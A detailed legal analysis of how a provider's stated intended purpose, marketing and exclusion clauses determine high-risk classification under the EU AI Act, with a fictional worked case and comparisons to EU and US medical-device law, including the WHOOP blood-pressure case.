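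A camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near has a safety function because its provider intends it to do that. A lift's door controller may be intended only for efficient operation, but it is still a safety component if a fault could injure a passenger. Writing "not a safety device" in the lift manual would help the provider only on the question of whether the controller has a safety function.

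The Commission's broad account of failure includes wrong outputs, loss of service, late responses and performance that drifts over time, whether the cause is a programming error or an unexpected input. However, the danger must be more than theoretical, and financial loss, inconvenience and damage to reputation do not count. The classification in the combustion example depends on the appliance's design, so a manufacturer could probably change it by adding an independent cut-off that shuts off the gas whatever the software does, but rewriting the brochure would not change it.

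The Commission published this draft before the July 2026 amendment, so it quotes the old definition of a safety component. The European Union then wrote much of the draft's reasoning into the Act. Under new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation are not safety components. Under Article 6(1b), however, such systems are safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. This exception counters a provider's argument that the phrase "intended to be used as a safety component" in Article 6(1) always requires a safety intention.

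The amendment leaves unclear how to treat failures that endanger only property. The definition in Article 3(14) covers failures that endanger "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A provider could argue that an optimiser whose failure would damage a building without hurting anyone is now outside the class. An authority could reply that software with such effects is not limited to "non-safety" aspects. The draft guidelines could not address this question.

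The system is high-risk only if the product law also requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product against the legal requirements. Some laws let a manufacturer do the check itself if it applies official technical standards. According to the European Commission, choosing this option does not change the system's class, and the EU's new toy safety law confirms this for toys. Article 6(1c) now excludes products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The provider's wording does not directly affect this step, although some product laws, including the one on medical devices, depend on a product's purpose.

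The amendment moved the European Union's machinery law to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly. AI safety components in machines can still be high-risk, but the requirements for them will come from the machinery law. The Commission must add those requirements through legislation that applies by 2 August 2028.

### Where foreseeable misuse enters

Foreseeable misuse does not by itself bring a system under Annex III, but predictable user behaviour can matter under Annex I, because the test there depends on whether a failure would create a real hazard. The European Commission notes that a smart door lock or a child-lock function may be a safety component, depending on its design and "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", especially where children are involved.

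Misuse matters mainly after classification, in the risk management that Article 9 requires for high-risk systems. In the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, the provider must identify the foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose, then evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under foreseeable misuse. For example, an employer might use a tool for ranking applicants to score existing staff and dismiss those with the lowest scores. The provider has to evaluate that risk even if its terms forbid the practice.

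Article 9 is less clear about what the provider must do after evaluating the risks of misuse. The duty to adopt measures refers to the risks identified for the intended purpose, so on a literal reading it does not extend to misuse. But Article 9(5) requires the overall remaining risk to be acceptable, which is hard to show if the provider ignores a danger it has evaluated. These duties cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

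To check this part of the file, the official can compare the prohibited uses in the usage policy with the misuse covered in the risk assessment. If the policy forbids using the tool for dismissals but the risk assessment does not mention them, the official can ask why.

### Who checks the classification

The provider makes the first assessment, and claiming an exemption does not in itself require an authority's approval before sale. Under Article 80(1), quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*, a market surveillance authority must later evaluate the system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the provider wrongly exempted it under Article 6(3). Dated statements by the provider that contradict each other can supply that reason. If Tessel registered its software as "preparatory" in the same month that it published a story about shortlisting, the two texts together would justify asking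 for its assessment.

The evaluation follows the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. Article 6(5) set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for those guidelines, but the consultation on the draft was open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Officials and providers should check which version was current when a provider made its assessment.

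If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring it into compliance without undue delay. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, the authority informs the Commission and other member states if people use the system outside the authority's country, and it takes provisional measures if the provider does not act. A provider that fails to correct the problem faces a fine.

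The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the high-risk rules. The provider's motive matters for the fine, but not for the classification itself. An honest mistake about whether a task is preparatory leads to correction. A message telling sales staff to avoid the word "ranking" in writing while demonstrating the ranking feature to customers would be strong evidence of circumvention.

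Article 80(1) refers only to systems that the provider exempted under Article 6(3). It does not expressly cover a provider that denies having any Annex III purpose, as Tessel might do by citing its usage policy. In that case, the authority would probably rely on its general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation, such as demanding documents and opening investigations. The European Commission describes the Article 80 power more broadly, as a power to evaluate how systems are classified, but the final guidelines would need to explain how that fits the article's wording.

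The reviewer may be a national authority or the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Exceptions include products under Annex I and AI for critical infrastructure. Tessel Draft runs on another developer's model, so a national authority would normally review it. If that developer sold a ranking tool of its own, the AI Office would review it, and could inspect premises and order the company to give access to the system.

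A national authority that suspects such a developer can ask the AI Office to step in. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the request must describe the facts, name the provisions the company may have infringed and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act.

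## General-purpose assistants and clauses that exclude high-risk uses

When a provider sells a tool for ranking applicants, an official can check whether Annex III lists that use. Chat and office assistants are harder to classify, because their providers offer them for almost any kind of work and may never mention recruitment, credit or exams. The Act defines a general-purpose system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, but classification under Annex III depends on what the provider intends. An official therefore has to decide which of an assistant's possible uses its provider intends.

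Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers general-purpose assistants and clauses that exclude high-risk uses. Adam Leon Smith (2026), who writes about AI regulation and standards, summarized it in the headline *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*. The headline leaves out that this default applies only where the provider has not consistently limited the system's use.

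### What paragraph 12 requires

The first sentence of paragraph 12 makes the provider's description relevant for systems with several purposes and for general-purpose systems. This adds little to Article 3(12), but it rules out the argument that a general-purpose assistant has no intended purpose and so can never be intended for a use listed in Annex III.

Under the central rule, the Commission deems a system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, and treats the system as high-risk, if two conditions hold. The provider's materials must present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions", and they must fail to limit its use consistently or to exclude high-risk uses. The draft joins the kinds of material with "or", so a single brochure that makes this broad claim may meet the first condition even if the manual describes the system more narrowly.

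The word "deemed" means that a provider must point to limits in its materials to avoid high-risk classification. Proving that its managers never thought about hiring is not enough. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), calls this a presumption that "may set a high bar". But the guidelines are not binding, so they cannot create a legal fiction. An authority relying on paragraph 12 would still have to persuade a court that Article 3(12) supports the result.

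The Commission adds that the rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. An assistant that reads and compares documents can feasibly rank CVs, and some employers will foreseeably try it. If the assistant accepts only text, it could not identify faces in a crowd. But the words "in particular" mean that feasibility and foreseeability are not strict requirements. On a literal reading, the rule could apply to a provider because of a use that its product performs badly and that nobody expects.

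Under the sentence on exclusion clauses, merely asserting that high-risk uses are excluded does not help a provider whose "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes them. A clause can therefore work if nothing else in the materials contradicts it. "Examples" plainly include demonstrations, ready-made prompts and customer stories. "Positioning" is vaguer. A subscription called "Assistant for HR" would surely count as promoting a high-risk use, but it is less clear whether one described as "for every team" would, although most large companies have an HR team.

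Finally, the provider should describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. The Commission does not define these terms, but a sensible reading is that the provider should make the limits easy for customers to find and understand before they buy, name the excluded activities, and state the same limits everywhere. "Not for high-risk uses" would not be concrete enough, because an office manager cannot tell from it whether sorting CVs is allowed.

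Paragraphs 11 and 77 affect how strictly an official should apply these rules. In paragraph 11, the Commission expects providers to describe a system's functions "leaving no ambiguity" about its scope, which makes the provider responsible for anything it leaves unsaid. In paragraph 77, it equates "intended to be used" in Annex III with the purpose "as defined by the provider", so a provider that has said nothing about hiring could quote this paragraph in its defence.

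### Whether the text is final

The Commission appears not to have adopted the final guidelines by 5 December 2026, so paragraph 12 still stands as published in May. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the text would classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk.

When the final version appears, the words to check are "deemed" and "in particular", along with any new examples of an exclusion that works.

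### Prohibitions and conditions in developers' policies

The usage policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between December 2024 and October 2025 mostly set conditions for the sensitive uses that overlap with Annex III instead of banning them. All three companies revise these policies.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, education, credit, insurance and essential public services. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, dated December 2024, has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights, with employment, finance, housing and social welfare among its examples. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 lists CV screening, hiring tools, loan approvals and the scoring of prospective students as high-risk uses. For these uses, customers must have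 a qualified professional review the output and must disclose the use of AI, but only if the use is consumer-facing.

These rules permit hiring uses as long as a person checks the result, but in the Commission's view, that check does not change a system's purpose. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital-rights group, would be stricter. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the group says some of the Commission's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, and warns that people may rely too heavily on the system's output.

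If such a policy were the only limit on a broadly advertised assistant, an official following the draft would probably conclude that the provider intends it for hiring as well. Stricter terms for a particular product or for EU customers could change that conclusion, as could an actual prohibition elsewhere in the policy. OpenAI, for example, also forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. That may rule out ranking job applicants by personality, but it is unlikely to rule out ranking them by years of experience.

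### Does the general-purpose category survive?

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 of the draft together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose system. Under paragraph 90, a component of a larger high-risk system does not qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. In BSA's view, a customer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose modifies its intended purpose and should be responsible for it under Article 25(1)(c).

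Article 25(1)(c) gives BSA some support. Under it, a third party becomes the provider of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", if the system has not been classified as high-risk and the third party modifies its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The quoted words would have nothing to apply to if all general-purpose systems were high-risk from the day of sale, so legislators expected at least some of them to start outside the high-risk class.

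Under paragraph 12, these clauses can still apply to general-purpose systems whose providers consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider can still offer an assistant that drafts, translates, summarises and writes code for any customer while excluding the uses in Annex III. The Commission changes the default, so a provider that stays silent now carries the risk. The word "eliminate" overstates that change, though it is a large one for companies that advertise to everybody.

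BSA claims that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer modifies its purpose, which goes further than the text. A customer modifies the purpose only by using the system outside it. If the provider's own video shows the assistant ranking applicants, an employer that uses it to rank applicants has not modified its purpose. An official must therefore determine the original purpose under Article 3(12) before applying Article 25(1)(c), and BSA assumes that this purpose never includes high-risk uses.

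BSA also argues that a general-purpose system cannot meet the criteria when the provider places it on the market, which is when classification happens. The Commission agrees in paragraph 78 that classification happens then. But the provider already has its brochure and terms by that point, so an official can still read them. The timing does make one customer's use a year later poor evidence of the system's purpose at launch.

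Article 75(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, is also a sign that general-purpose providers can face the high-risk rules directly. It requires authorities to work with the AI Office where they suspect non-compliance in general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. It concerns supervision and does not classify systems as high-risk, but it would be odd if no provider of such systems could ever have to meet the high-risk requirements.

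BSA argues that providers may be unable to control or see what customers do. That is true of many software companies, but customers know even less about the model. A retailer that became the provider of a CV-ranking system would have to produce technical documentation for software it did not build. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate and supply information, but not if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores a clear exclusion may therefore have all the duties of a provider without a right to the documents it needs to meet them.

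The same provision gives legal weight to a provider's clear statement, which supports BSA's request that contract terms and acceptable use policies count. BSA also asks for examples of limits that are "consistent" enough, and there seems to be no good reason to refuse. But its proposed test is looser than the Act, because it would exempt a system whose provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. A company can intend a use without designing specifically for it, as is the case for most uses of a chat assistant.

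### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK, 2026) objects on different grounds in its *Statement* on the draft. Paragraph 12 refers to reasonably foreseeable uses, while Article 3(13) describes misuse in almost the same words. DIHK says this makes intended purpose and misuse hard to tell apart.

In paragraph 12, the Commission looks first at how the provider has presented the system. Foreseeability adds weight only once the provider has offered the system broadly without consistent limits. The objection would succeed if foreseeability were enough by itself, because every foreseeable misuse would then be an intended use and Article 3(13) would have no effect. A use counts as misuse if the provider's materials consistently exclude it, however many customers try it. If the provider offers the system for any office task and excludes nothing, an employer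 that uses it to rank applicants is using it as intended.

The Commission never states that a consistent exclusion defeats foreseeability, so an official could misread the paragraph as allowing predictable behaviour to override a well-drafted limit. A sentence stating the rule explicitly in the final guidelines would remove the doubt.

DIHK also observes that providers cannot define every application in advance, partly because AI systems may adapt after deployment. This is a fair point about listing permitted uses but a weaker one about excluding high-risk ones, since Annex III is a closed list that providers can read before launch. DIHK also worries that a provider might lose the grace period for systems already on the market by deleting an exclusion clause.

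To reduce the uncertainty, DIHK asks for sample wording, positive and negative examples, a self-assessment template and a checklist of the minimum information needed to define a purpose. It also wants companies that describe their systems openly and in good faith to be able to rely on their own assessment, with sanctions reserved for deliberate misrepresentation. The Act already does part of this, because it penalizes misclassification only when the aim was circumvention. But if good faith protected the classification itself, an honest mistake could leave applicants ranked by an unchecked tool.

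### Looking past the stated purpose

Some respondents want authorities to rely closely on what the provider has declared. ACT, an association of small app developers, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to confirm that classification follows the "stated intended purpose and instructions for use" rather than the theoretical capabilities of the underlying model. ACT is thinking of a small company that builds a narrow product on another company's general-purpose model.

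For that company, Article 3(12) supports ACT's position, because a model developer's broad claims do not widen the purpose of a narrow product that another company builds on the model. The European Commission reasons similarly in a footnote on procurement software. It says that a tool for evaluating tenders does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory assess a bid from a self-employed person, provided that the tool does not in effect select or exclude the person rather than the proposal.

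ACT's phrase is too narrow if "stated" covers only the manual and the sentence headed "intended purpose". A demonstration video also counts because it is sales material, so an official who compares the video with the terms is comparing two of the provider's own statements. ACT seems to accept this, since it asks for protection where a provider limits the purpose clearly across its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials.

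The doubt is greater where a provider has said nothing about a sensitive use. Article 3(12) refers to the use "as specified" in the provider's information, including its specific context and conditions. "Use it for any task at work" arguably specifies every task at work, but "Helps you write and think" specifies no context, and a court might find that it cannot amount to an intention to support hiring. Paragraph 12 is well supported where a provider promotes a use, reasonably supported where it offers the system for everything, and least supported where the materials are vague.

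Critics on the other side think that relying on intention already leaves out too much. In *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy complains that the "intentionality" requirement makes it very difficult to classify almost any application that affects elections as high-risk. It thinks even the microtargeting of political advertisements hardly fits. Paragraph 12 would ease the problem for a broadly marketed assistant with no exclusions, but not for a specialised advertising tool that its provider describes in neutral terms.

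### When a customer becomes the provider

If the provider's exclusion holds, responsibility may move to the customer, but the Act has little on this. DLA Piper starts from the position that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense", because the user chooses the task. This is wrong under Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose as the use intended by the provider. It better describes Article 25(1)(c), under which a user can replace the original purpose with its own.

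The Act does not explain how a user changes a system's purpose. A recruiter who once pastes forty applications into an assistant against its terms has misused it, but it is hard to argue that she has modified its purpose. A company that writes a standing instruction for the assistant to score every application, connects it to its careers page and trains its staff to use the scores has given the system a new purpose in the ordinary sense. Shared prompts, templates and regular but informal use fall between these cases. CADE reports that CDT Europe wants the guidelines to specify when deployers who change a system's purpose take on provider responsibilities. ACT wants an assurance that ordinary configuration, fine-tuning (further training of a model on extra examples) and contextual deployment will not unexpectedly trigger those responsibilities.

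ACT's request goes too far on one point. Companies often turn a general assistant into a screening tool by configuring it, so whether the work is "ordinary" cannot be the test. A better test is what the company configured the system to do. Until the Commission issues its promised guidelines on Article 25, a customer should assume that documented, repeated use for an Annex III task may make the customer a provider. An official looking for evidence would ask for the saved instructions, the internal guidance and the dates.

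### A worked case: Tessel Assist

In January 2028 the fictional company Tessel launches a second product, Tessel Assist, a general assistant for businesses. The home page describes it as "One assistant for every team". A video on the page shows a manager uploading thirty applications, receiving them ranked by fit, and inviting the top five to interview. The assistant's prompt library includes "Compare these candidates". The terms of service include the clause "Customers may not use Tessel Assist to make hiring decisions."

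Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates, and Tessel's video shows both uses. The video closely matches the European Commission's example of a high-risk CV-matching tool, whose output includes a list of the "top 5 candidates".

Tessel Assist is high-risk even if, as Tessel's lawyer might argue, ranking applicants is not one of the hiring decisions the terms forbid. In that case, the clause does not exclude ranking. If ranking does count as a hiring decision, the video promotes a use the terms forbid, and the clause fails under paragraph 12. Tessel also cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, because ranking applicants by fit is profiling.

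An official can reach this result without the contested part of paragraph 12, because the video specifies the use. The replies from BSA and ACT would not help Tessel much either, since both assume that the provider actually limits its system. The dispute could matter if the facts were different.

| Tessel's materials | Likely class | Strength of the legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Video ranks applicants; terms exclude hiring decisions | High-risk | Strong: Article 3(12) covers the video directly |
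| No video; "for any task at work"; no exclusions | High-risk under paragraph 12 | Reasonable, but open to challenge |
| No video; "for every team"; terms exclude hiring decisions | Uncertain | Weak: depends on whether the slogan is "positioning" |
| No video; "helps you write"; no exclusions | High-risk only on a strict reading | Weak: the materials specify no context |
| Every document describes office drafting and names the excluded uses | Not high-risk | Strong for the provider |

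Tessel can now build a compliant recruitment product or withdraw from recruitment. If it withdraws, deleting the video would not be enough, because the terms exclude only hiring decisions and leave other uses in Annex III open. The rewritten materials might look like this:

| Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | "One assistant for every team" | "Drafts, summarises and translates business documents. Not for assessing applicants, staff, students or anyone's credit." |
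| Video | Ranks thirty applicants | Turns meeting notes into a project plan |
| Prompt library | "Compare these candidates" | Prompts for letters, minutes and reports |
| Terms of service | "Customers may not use Tessel Assist to make hiring decisions." | "Do not use Tessel Assist to find, filter, score, rank or assess job applicants, even if a person makes the final decision." Separate sentences cover staff evaluation, credit, insurance, public benefits and education |
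| Help pages | Explain how to upload CVs | Repeat the limits and explain them with examples |
| Sales guidance | Suggests a hiring demonstration for HR managers | Tells staff to decline requests for one |

The new clause uses verbs because customers understand activities better than legal categories. It includes "find" because the Commission treats tools that search online platforms for candidates as high-risk. The words "even if a person makes the final decision" keep customers from assuming that a shortlist is harmless. Tessel can add a reference to the rest of Annex III at the end, but that reference alone would not be concrete enough.

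Tessel can still serve HR departments, which may use the assistant to draft a staff handbook. According to the Commission's examples, the recruitment entry also does not cover answering new employees' questions about company policies or placing general advertisements about the firm as an employer, provided the advertisements are not tied to a vacancy.

Some clerical help with recruitment falls in between. The Commission treats tools that schedule interviews, acknowledge applications, confirm a professional licence against an official register or file CVs in a searchable database as Annex III uses that qualify for the exemption, so Tessel would have to document its assessment and register the product. It would also have to rewrite the limit on its home page to say exactly which recruitment tasks it supports. The database carries a further risk, because a search function that orders CVs by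 how well they match a vacancy is ranking applicants again.

To withdraw, Tessel has to drop the slogan "for every team" and any customer story about faster shortlisting, as well as the video, and replace the brochures it gave to resellers. Its sales staff can no longer win a tender by promising help with applications, and Tessel cannot privately agree to a use that its public terms forbid. These are serious losses if the hiring feature was the main reason customers paid for the product, but a seller unwilling to accept them should not expect the exclusion to hold.

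The provider need not block the function in the software, because paragraph 12 calls for limits in the provider's description. A warning when a user uploads a batch of CVs would still be good supporting evidence. A later section discusses how much weight authorities should give to records of what customers do.

Tessel can keep the ranking feature by selling it as a separate product, Tessel Recruit, and meeting the high-risk requirements for that product alone. The two products must actually be separate, because if Assist passes CVs to Recruit and presents the resulting list, the Commission would assess them together.

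The new materials do not change Tessel's status for the months before it issued them. A customer that bought Tessel Assist in January and used it to rank applicants was using the product as advertised, so the customer did not modify the intended purpose, and Tessel was the provider of a high-risk system. Tessel should tell existing customers about the new limits and keep dated copies of both versions of the materials.

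Suppose a retailer buys the product in June, after the change, and sets it up to score every application to its shops. The retailer has probably modified the intended purpose, and under Article 25(1)(c) it takes on the provider's obligations for that use. It will find them hard to meet because Tessel does not have to hand over its documentation. Article 25(2) exempts Tessel because it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

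## Health software: how claims make a program a medical device

The purpose of AI health software can affect its status under two sets of rules. A program that counts as a medical device must meet device law and may also be high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. Unlike the high-risk rules so far, device law has decided cases about sellers who denied the purpose that others saw in their product.

### The European cases

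Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 (MDR), a program is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose listed in Article 2(1), such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The law firm Sidley writes in *Is my product a medical device* that Article 2(12) names much the same sources of intended purpose as the AI Act, but adds the label and the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the medical evidence. The MDR also covers some products without a medical purpose, which are listed in Annex XVI.

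In the Brain Products case of 2012, the Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a product falls outside the medical device directive then in force if its manufacturer does not intend it for a medical purpose. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the Dutch company BioSemi sold a system called ActiveTwo, which recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that it was a medical device whatever BioSemi intended and therefore needed certification. The directive gave this argument some support because it listed the "investigation" of a "physiological process" among a device's purposes without mentioning illness.

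The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed that a product whose nature is solely medical should count as a device even if its manufacturer does not describe it as one, according to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*. Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* attributes this view to the ruling, but it comes from his opinion, which does not bind the Court. He also rejected a purely objective test because it would stop companies from marketing products for research. ActiveTwo had a real use outside medicine, so the case did not depend on how to classify a product that has none.

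France required programs that help doctors prescribe drugs to pass a national certification. A trade association, Snitem, and Philips France objected that some of these programs already carried the CE marking, which shows that a device meets EU rules. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as Snitem, the CJEU held that a program is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, excessive doses or contraindications (reasons not to give a drug), even if the program does not act on the body. Use in a medical setting is not enough to make a program a device, because its purpose must be specifically medical.

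The CJEU inferred the software's medical purpose from what the software did with a patient's data, without needing promotional material. A program that only stores records, names the generic version of a drug or displays the contraindications from the drug maker's leaflet is not a medical device. If a product has several modules, only those that meet the definition need the CE marking, and the manufacturer must identify where each module ends. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter about products divided into modules.

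### Claims without a medical function

The CJEU returned to the question on 2 July 2026, in a case about blank patient wristbands. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Zebra Technologies, had advertised that good wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient, and cited statistics on medical errors. A German association against unfair competition argued that the bands were therefore medical devices and that the distributor, Diagramm Halbach, should have checked for the CE marking.

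The judges rejected the claim on two grounds. First, only statements about how people use a product help determine its intended purpose, and the remarks about patient safety were merely promotional context. Second, a product must be objectively capable of a medical function, and the wristbands just identified patients, which a nameplate could do equally well.

The law firm Heuking argues in *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) that the function test protects products with no medical function and also stops manufacturers from escaping the MDR by leaving out a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke agrees that deleting medical language does not free a true device, but says a device must have both a medical purpose and a medical function. That requirement might seem to let a manufacturer escape by staying silent about its purpose, so the two positions are consistent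 only if courts infer the purpose from everything the manufacturer writes about use. A manual that tells a nurse how to enter a patient's weight and read a dose warning describes a medical use, even if the word "medical" never appears.

The test also leaves unclear whether software that does not work can be a device. If an app is marketed as detecting skin cancer from photographs but gives random answers, its seller could argue that it is incapable of diagnosis and so is not a device. The Court was more likely referring to the kind of output than to its accuracy. Otherwise the least accurate products would escape regulation as devices, and the ban in Article 7 of the MDR on ascribing functions that a device lacks would apply to few products.

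Article 7 (*Claims*) prohibits text, names, trademarks and pictures in labels, instructions and advertising that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A manufacturer may not create a false impression about treatment or diagnosis, fail to disclose a likely risk of the intended use, or suggest uses outside the purpose for which the device passed its conformity assessment. A brochure that adds a new use can therefore be evidence of a wider intended purpose and also breach Article 7 itself. Osborne Clarke warns that a mismatch between a device's advertised and assessed uses can lead to corrective action or restrictions on its certificate.

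Heuking and Sidley distinguish administrative AI tools from medical devices by their output. A program that transcribes a consultation or drafts a referral letter can be administrative. A program is probably a device if it ranks possible diagnoses, predicts that a patient will deteriorate or suggests a dose. Sidley advises companies to check each feature separately and to check again when the features or the marketing change.

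### Objective intent in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar statutory definition but may consider more evidence. Its rule, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. As under the AI Act, nobody has to prove what managers privately wanted. The evidence may be what the company or its representatives express, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It may also be the product's use, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises.

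A device's intended use can change after it leaves the manufacturer. A distributor or seller that intends a different use must supply adequate labelling for it.

When the FDA amended its intended-use rule in 2021, some commenters wanted it to count only promotional claims, and others objected to the words "design or composition". The agency refused both requests and explained why in *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (Federal Register, 2021). Nothing in the statute limits the evidence to claims, and four Supreme Court justices had pointed out in a dissent that Congress wrote "intended", not "claimed". Under a claims-only test, a seller could avoid the law by saying nothing or by printing something untrue. The FDA cited a prosecution over balloons of laughing gas sold in the car park of a rock concert. The judge reasoned that buyers learned all they needed to know from the setting, and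 that the lack of a label might even strengthen the case.

Claims matter more for some products than others. The FDA noted that honey has no therapeutic effect, so it becomes a drug only through a claim that it cures disease, whereas a substance with a strong effect on the body can be a drug without any claim. In software, the closest equivalent to a substance's effect is probably the program's output. A food diary would therefore need a medical claim to be a device, while a program that calculates an insulin dose could be one without any claim.

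The amendment also settled how much a company's knowledge of unapproved uses counts as evidence of its intent, which had mattered because doctors often use authorised devices for unapproved purposes. The FDA had proposed new wording in 2015 and issued a rule in 2017 that never took effect. Under the final text, the agency does not regard a firm as intending a new use "based solely" on its knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) describes the new rule as a modest improvement.

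The protection covers only devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from advance notification, and only use by health care providers. A company that has never sought authorisation for its program cannot rely on it, and neither can a company that knows patients are using its product to treat themselves. Even where the protection applies, the word "solely" lets the FDA combine a firm's knowledge with other evidence.

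### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

In 2025 the FDA applied this rule to WHOOP, a Boston company that makes fitness bands. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature estimated a user's daily blood pressure from overnight sensor data, after the user had logged a reading from an ordinary cuff. According to The FDA Group, the company's announcement carried a bold notice that the feature was "not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions". WHOOP relied on section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which excludes from the definition of a device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

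The FDA rejected this defence in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July. It argued mainly that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product that supplies one is for diagnosis even if nobody mentions diagnosis. The FDA had already cleared blood-pressure monitors whose labels did not refer to those conditions. It also pointed to the design, which placed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range, and to WHOOP's statement that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. In the FDA's view, the disclaimers could not outweigh these facts. The agency also had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

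The argument from inherent association would also cover weight tracking, because body weight is just as closely tied to the diagnosis of obesity. Yet the FDA has long treated weight tracking as a wellness use. The gauge and the evidence of actual use supported the FDA's position better because they concerned this product in particular. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that less than a month before the warning, the US health secretary had told Congress he wanted all Americans to use wearables, with WHOOP among his examples. Bloomberg Law reported in August that the company had refused to switch the feature off (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025).

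On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its policy on wellness products. *General Wellness* (2026) now allows a wearable to estimate blood pressure without device regulation if it is non-invasive, its output is solely for wellness and it does not guide medical treatment. Values that resemble clinical ones need validation, for example through the manufacturer's own tests.

| Issue | FDA's warning letter, July 2025 | FDA's guidance, January 2026 |
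|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a blood-pressure reading | Diagnosis, because of what the reading is | Wellness, if the maker intends only that and all materials agree |
| Risk | Not low, because a false reading can delay treatment | Low for a wrist wearable with validated values |
| "Medical-grade" | Quoted among WHOOP's claims | Takes a product out of the wellness policy |
| Notice that the product is not for diagnosis | Cannot outweigh the design | Appears in an example of an acceptable product for athletes |

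Neither the statute nor rule 801.4 changed between the two documents. The FDA gave the maker's description more weight for this kind of output and attached conditions to it. References to specific diseases, diagnostic thresholds or clinical accuracy, in either the advertising or the user interface, can disqualify a product that reports such values. The guidance does not bind the FDA, so a company that relies on it should keep its validation data and watch for revisions.

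The FDA closed the WHOOP case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) stated that the agency did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified". The letter cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, but did not describe those changes. SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature* presented the outcome as a victory for WHOOP, which said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and validated the results against clinical readings. However, the FDA did not concede that the original feature had been lawful or that the modified one is not a device, and any further change could reopen the question.

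### Chatbots that answer health questions

Unlike a blood-pressure feature, which has one kind of output, a chat assistant may explain a diet in one reply and interpret chest pain in the next. By default, EU device law does not treat such general-purpose software as a medical device merely because people use it in health care. The CJEU relied on a recital to this effect in Snitem, and recital 19 of the MDR repeats the rule and extends it to software for lifestyle and wellbeing. A doctor who asks a general assistant about a dose therefore does not turn it into a medical device.

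This is almost the reverse of the default in paragraph 12 of the draft AI Act guidelines, so a provider's silence about sensitive uses can count against it under Annex III but in its favour under the MDR. The provider loses this advantage when it adds a health mode, advertises symptom checks or publishes prompts for interpreting blood tests, since these are statements about a specific medical use.

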